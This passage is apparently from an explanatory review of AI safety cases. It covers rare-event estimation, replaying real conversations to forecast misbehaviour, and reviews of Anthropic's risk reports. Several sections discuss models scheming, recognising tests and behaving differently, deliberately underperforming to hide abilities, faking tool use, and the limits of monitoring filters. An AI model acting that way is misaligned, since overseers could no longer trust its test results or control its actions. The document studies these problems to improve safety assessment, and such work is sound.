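The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, has since tried to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights without running it on any inputs. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, its researchers moved to a simpler problem, networks with random weights. They try to estimate one particular network's average output over random inputs, whereas the theories of wide networks described earlier mostly average over all possible random initial weights.

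*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses quantities called cumulants. The first cumulant is the average and the second is the variance. Higher ones are zero for a bell curve and measure departures from it. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs and calculates how each layer's weights and neurons change them, until it reaches the output. For networks of a fixed depth, tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error that shrinks as 1/nᴷ as the width n grows.

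In networks with 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions had about 1/1,000 of the squared error of sampling for the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, they had 1/10 to 1/100 of it. With eight, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling, although the theory implies that they would do better in a wide enough network.

The advantage was especially clear for rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error below 30%. That many samples would usually have included no examples of the event. The algorithm continued to beat the other methods for probabilities down to about one in 50 million.

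This is the closest anyone has come to calculating the odds of a rare event in a network from the properties of its parts, as large deviation theory does for a gas. It also depends on a similar assumption. The network with four hidden layers has about 328,000 weights, all drawn independently at random, and its inputs follow a bell curve. Training destroys that independence, and nobody has an exact formula for the distribution of text that people send to a chatbot.

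Wu and colleagues propose treating a trained network's weights as a mixture of structure and randomness, using information from the training process to identify the structure. They haven't yet developed this into a method. They used their estimates to train a network with eight neurons per layer to imitate one with 16, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. The approach is therefore still far from handling a language model with billions of trained weights.

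The Alignment Research Center's long-term plan rests on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. It holds that a method that reasons from a network's structure can estimate anything at least as well as sampling can, if it has a suitable explanation of that structure. The Center's *Competing with sampling* adds that an algorithm must be able to use the explanation, but a person need not understand it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the goal as estimating how often a model will cause a catastrophe. That would also require a mathematical definition of a good or bad outcome, which nobody has for ordinary use. Without one, even a perfect estimate could be of the wrong quantity and so be little help.

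### Replaying real conversations

The most direct comparison of forecasts with what happened in use comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues described a way to test a new model on conversations people had already had with an older one. They removed identifying information, kept each conversation up to one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as disallowed sexual content and lying about tool use. Because the conversations are real, the new model is less likely to recognise them as a test.

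The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the failure rates in actual use, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models.

Across 60 forecasts for three models, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. When a rate changed by at least half between models, the forecasts usually got the direction right. For 13 of these changes, the researchers could compare the forecasts with OpenAI's usual tests on deliberately difficult prompts. The forecasts got the direction right 12 times and the tests seven times.

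A high correlation is easier to achieve when some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. So the researchers also compared their GPT-5.4 forecasts with the assumption that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The forecasts were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but they were no better overall. They were closer for eight of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by at least half, but for only three of the nine whose rate changed less. The method is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, but the developer doesn't know in advance whether it will.

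The largest error was 21-fold, for GPT-5.4 using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted this would happen in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but it happened in 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the replay system and the real one, rather than from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the real system, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

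Copying the real system is harder for agents, because their actions depend on files and websites that may have changed since the original conversation. The researchers had another language model imitate the responses of the tools that agents use. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the researchers gave the imitating model access to the original session, the code as it was at the time and records of earlier tool use.

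Outsiders can use the method too, but less accurately. Replaying WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, gave an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for OpenAI's recent private data. About 64% of the time, replaying the public conversations correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often. OpenAI had doubted that public data would work at all, partly because people who agree to publish their chats may avoid sensitive subjects.

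These forecasts concern misbehaviour that is uncommon but not extremely rare. The researchers set out to detect new kinds that occurred in at least about 0.003% of replies, which is roughly the highest failure rate consistent with seeing no failures in 100,000 tests. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest choosing riskier conversations more often and correcting for this afterwards, as in importance sampling. This could reveal rarer failures in the kinds of conversation people already have, but not failures that depend on a new ability the old conversations gave the model no reason to use.

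## What can aggregate laws contribute to a safety case?

Aggregate laws can help developers show that a model lacks a dangerous skill, predict when a later model will have it, and estimate harms that add up over many uses. They are much less useful for showing that a model will never do something catastrophic. A safety case may include all of these claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

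### How engineers build a safety case

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and aircraft and car makers later adopted them. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain that making a safety case starts with hazards, or potential sources of harm. The risk from a hazard combines the probability and severity of the harm. Engineers remove a hazard if they can. Otherwise they make the harm less likely or less severe, and someone has to take responsibility for accepting the remaining risk.

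British regulation requires that remaining risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means engineers can stop reducing it when further effort would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. This rule avoids a problem with calculating risk as probability times severity. The severity of human extinction would seem infinite, so a model with even a tiny chance of causing it would seem infinitely risky.

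The written case starts from one broad claim and splits it into narrower ones. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) give an example about cyberattacks in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. The main claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It rests on the claims that the model would not make attackers better at conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. The case then presents evidence for these narrower claims, such as test results, and arguments for why the evidence supports them.

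Developers sometimes present evidence for a safety claim without arguing why the evidence supports it. Feakins and colleagues criticise the cyber example for this, because its claim about new kinds of attack rests directly on evidence. A low score on a hacking test supports such a claim only if someone can explain why a real attack would be at least as hard as the test.

Engineers call the remaining doubts "defeaters". One defeater for a hacking test is that the testers may not have brought out the model's full ability. Barrett and colleagues recommend asking outsiders to look for flaws in the case, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

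They also tried to quantify confidence. For a fragment of the cyber case with seven components that all had to hold, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component to be 95% confident in the whole, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. With 70 independent components at 99.3% each, confidence in the whole would be only 61%. The requirement is less strict when several separate arguments support the same claim, because one can fail without invalidating the others.

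Feakins and colleagues discuss an objection by Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases make developers reason worse and would rather they concentrated on collecting evidence. Safety engineers have a similar worry about "paper safety", in which people write the document only to approve a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues answer that developers preparing a proper safety case collect evidence about risks from the start of development, before they have a finished model to defend.

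### Which claims an average can support

Aggregate laws are easiest to apply to harms that add up. Suppose a chatbot answers a billion questions a day and 0.01% of its answers contain a mistake that wastes ten minutes of someone's time. People then lose a million minutes, or nearly two years, every day. A million representative tests would turn up about 100 such mistakes, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 10%. If the mistakes tend to occur together, the daily total will vary more, but its long-run average will be the same. Averages are best at describing lesser harms like these, or the psychological effects of a model that flatters its users, but research on AI safety cases often leaves such harms out to concentrate on catastrophes.

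Averages are also fairly good evidence for what Barrett and colleagues call an inability argument, which holds that a model can't cause some harm because it lacks the skill. Testers don't have to rule out a success that occurs once in a billion attempts, because one correct set of instructions among a million wrong ones is of little use to someone who can't tell which is correct.

This reasoning is weaker when attempts are easy to check. If a model produces a working piece of attack software once in 1,000 tries, someone who can test each version automatically has a 63% chance of getting one that works within 1,000 tries. The tolerable success rate therefore depends on how much a failed attempt sets the attacker back.

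Scaling laws and time horizons are well suited to forecasting when a model will reach a capability threshold. A forecast that is wrong by several months can still give a developer time to prepare, if the developer allows for the error.

Claims that a single catastrophic act will not happen require evidence about the tail. So do the other two kinds of argument that Barrett and colleagues describe, when the harm is severe enough. Both apply to models that could cause harm. One is that safeguards will prevent the harm (control), and the other is that the model can be trusted not to cause it (trustworthiness). In either case, a success rate of 99.9% may be far too low.

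### Fewer than one catastrophe in ten billion uses

Suppose a developer has to show that a model will produce fewer than one catastrophic output in 10¹⁰ uses. Feakins and colleagues quote one definition of catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. The developer runs a million representative tests and sees no catastrophic outputs. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate could still be as high as three in a million, which would mean 30,000 catastrophes in 10¹⁰ uses.

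More tests could close the gap, but the developer would need 30 billion of them. Otherwise, another argument has to reduce the limit 30,000-fold.

An extreme-value forecast from a million requests to 10 billion would extrapolate 10,000-fold, about ten times as far as experiments have tested such forecasts. The developer would have to assume that the fitted line stays straight over that range and that the sample includes every important kind of dangerous request.

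**Inability.** A model that can't design a dangerous virus won't do so no matter how many times it is used. This is the only argument on the list that could close the whole gap at once. It assumes that the testers saw the model's full ability and that users can't supply what it lacks, for example by giving it better tools.

**Control.** A filter that misses only one in 30,000 catastrophic outputs would be enough. To show with 95% confidence that a filter is this good, the developer would have to stage about 90,000 such outputs and see the filter catch every one. The staged outputs would also have to resemble real ones, including those that occur when a confusing request causes both the model and the filter to make errors.

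A filter also prevents catastrophes only while it is switched on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its safeguards that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. If a filter is off for 1% of uses, and failures are as common in those uses as in the rest, up to 300 of the 30,000 catastrophes remain even if the filter works perfectly whenever it is on.

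**Trustworthiness.** Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab, on a training method that cut scheming (covertly pursuing a goal the developer did not intend) from over 10% to under 1% in tests. The developer in the example would need more than four tenfold reductions in a row, each applied to the failures that remained after the last. The developer would also have to assume that a model that behaves well in tests will behave well in use.

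**Limiting access.** Most uses of a chatbot give it no opportunity to cause a catastrophe. Suppose only one use in 10,000 involves something like control of a power grid. Then a million of the 10¹⁰ uses are dangerous, but only about 100 of the million tests involved such access. With no failures in those 100 tests, the failure rate among dangerous uses could still be as high as 3%, so the upper limit on catastrophes remains 30,000. If the developer instead runs all million tests on dangerous uses and sees no failures, the limit falls to three. Without knowing which uses are dangerous, the developer would need 10,000 times as many tests to reach that limit.

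In practice, a developer would combine several safeguards. Three that reduce the risk by factors of 100, 30 and 10 would together reduce it by a factor of 30,000, but only if they fail independently. If one failure in 1,000 gets past all three for the same reason, about 30 of every 30,000 potential catastrophes would still happen, instead of one.

The expected number of catastrophes also depends on how likely the argument is to be wrong. Suppose the developer is 95% confident that the catastrophe rate is one in 10¹⁰ uses, but thinks it would be one in a million if the argument is wrong. A model with that higher rate would still have a 37% chance of passing all million tests. Averaged over both possibilities, the expected number of catastrophes in 10¹⁰ uses is about 500, nearly all from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. To reduce that contribution to one, the developer would have to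 be 99.99% confident in the argument. If the argument had seven components like those in the cyber case, each would need about 99.999% confidence.

### Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of its models that resembles a safety case. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which models act against their developers' intentions, as "low", up from "very low" in February.

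Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds this part on eight claims, which call for different kinds of evidence:

- One claim is that the models probably don't have strong covert capabilities. This is an inability claim, so average performance is relevant.
- Another is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Expected harm is an average, though a few very rare disasters could account for most of it.
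- A claim about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts depends on the tail, because testers may never have tried those contexts.
- Several others concern whether safeguards would limit the harm, so they are control claims.

The claim that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely does not clearly belong to either group. A model that was misaligned almost everywhere would have many chances to fail a test. But the main worry is that it would hide its misalignment, and more tests of the same kind might not reveal it.

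Anthropic gives four reasons for this claim: experience with earlier models, experience with training designed to produce misalignment, these models' particular training, and the results of its alignment assessment. It describes each as making the problem "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". If the reasons were independent and each cut the odds by a factor of three, together they would cut them by a factor of 81. But experience with earlier models presumably comes partly from similar assessments, so a blind spot in those assessments could weaken more than one reason.

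In October, METR published an outside review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought Anthropic's report was far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought.

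METR's review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block publication or remove passages but did neither. METR agreed with the report's conclusion but doubted much of its reasoning, so its agreement is easy to misread as an endorsement of the safety case. The part of the reasoning that METR trusted most would become weaker with better models.

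### When the model gets better

METR had reached similar conclusions in its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which also relied on the limited capabilities of the models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of people who used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and vague answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

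On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It agreed because later evidence suggested that the model lacked the ability, including its own tests and the absence of public reports of the model automating any key field.

By June, METR (2026) could not establish an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's capabilities, even with a set of 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. It still judged that the model probably could not "fully and reliably" automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it made poor choices about what to measure on an open-ended research task. METR said that a more confident assessment would require more time, tests and information.

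METR also relied on a trend. The results were consistent with a model about as capable as the pace of earlier progress suggested, and Anthropic supplied a little evidence for the same conclusion. Here an aggregate law filled a gap in a safety assessment that direct tests couldn't fill. The trend is fairly weak evidence, however, because the pace of progress has changed.

Anthropic has the same problem with its tests. Its best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentator's summary.

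An inability argument can also fail before a model's 50% time horizon reaches the length of the dangerous project. Suppose the project would take a skilled person 160 hours, and the model's 50% horizon is 40 hours. On the S-shaped curve used to estimate the horizon, the model would already complete the project one time in five. To keep its success rate below 1%, its horizon would have to be under about 1.6 hours, and GPT-5 had already passed that. The real figures could be quite different, because METR's tasks are tidier than most projects and its curve is least certain at low success rates, which are the ones that matter for a severe harm.

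Forecasts can help a developer prepare for when the argument fails. If the argument holds until the horizon quadruples, it will last 14 months at the older doubling time of seven months, but only about seven months at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months. A developer who plans for 14 months could be without adequate safeguards for half a year.

The developer will then have to rely on control and trustworthiness arguments, the parts of Anthropic's case that Jurkovic and colleagues found less convincing. A longer record of models behaving well would not be enough by itself, since those models may have behaved well partly because they were unable to do much harm.

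### Measuring something that can recognise a test

A language model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Nobody can reliably correct for this the way physicists can correct for a thermometer that may slightly cool the gas it measures. Anthropic's report acknowledges as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. METR (2026) raised a similar concern about Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

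In OpenAI's work on replaying conversations, a language model could usually tell real agent sessions from simulated ones until the researchers made the simulation more realistic. This result doesn't show how often models notice tests on their own, because a model under test sees only one session and nobody asks it whether the session is real. But it suggests that the rate depends heavily on how well people design the test.

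Suppose the model in the ten-billion-use example recognises 90% of its million tests and never fails one that it recognises. Only the other 100,000 tests then count as evidence, and the limit rises from 30,000 catastrophes to 300,000. If the model recognises every test, the results provide no limit.

Even that calculation is probably too generous, because it assumes that the unrecognised tests are typical. Tests of catastrophic behaviour are often the least realistic, since few real conversations give a model a chance to sabotage a laboratory. Developers therefore have to invent most of the situations that a safety case is about, rather than replay real conversations as they can when testing ordinary behaviour.

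A model could also hide its ability by deliberately doing badly, and aggregate laws may help detect this. If the forecast score, based on smaller models, is 70%, give or take six points, a score of 40% is a good reason to investigate. A model that deliberately lowered its score by only five points would go undetected. This method would also fail if the smaller models had done the same, because the forecast would then be too low.

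Users also react to tests and safeguards. Someone whose request fails can reword it, try again, and share whatever works. Developers may train a model to do well on any number a regulator limits, but nobody can train steam to lower its pressure reading.

### What regulators could use

Supporters of a science of averages can point out that regulators rarely control rare events directly. A boiler inspector makes explosions rarer by checking that the boiler stays below a certain pressure and has a working safety valve, without calculating the probability that a particular crack will spread. Simon and colleagues, who proposed the learning mechanics programme, hope that theory will identify comparable quantities for AI. Lawmakers already use one such quantity, the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic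 risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

That number is easy to check, and scaling laws make it somewhat informative about a model's capabilities, although better methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount of computation. It is much less informative about how a model behaves. Engineers know how much pressure a steel plate of a given thickness can hold, but no one knows at what loss, temperature or amount of computation a network becomes unsafe, or whether such a limit exists.

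Feakins and colleagues argue that assurance has to rest mainly on other evidence. In their view, an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its makers took throughout development, and tests such as firing birds at it are only one step. For AI, this evidence might include what developers removed from the training data, which safeguards they added, how they respond when something goes wrong, and who has access to the model. They also expect many quantitative methods from other industries, including mathematical proofs about software, to work poorly on large neural networks.

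They are right that a clean test record is too little evidence when the risk is catastrophic. But careful development does not establish the probability of a catastrophe either. Aircraft engineers' design decisions are persuasive evidence of safety partly because well-tested laws describe how metal bends, cracks and wears out. A developer who removes dangerous chemistry from a model's training data has no comparable law to predict how much less often the model will give dangerous help. Good evidence about design would therefore also depend on better laws, so the two positions are closer than they look.

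AI companies' safety policies already combine average performance with other evidence. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels require stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain capabilities. Average performance can help a developer decide when to require these safeguards, but the developer needs other evidence that they work. Feakins and colleagues compare the companies' levels to the safety integrity levels that engineers use in other industries. Shared standards in those industries usually set out what each level requires, but AI has no settled standards of this kind.

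Even deciding when a model has reached a threshold takes judgment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.
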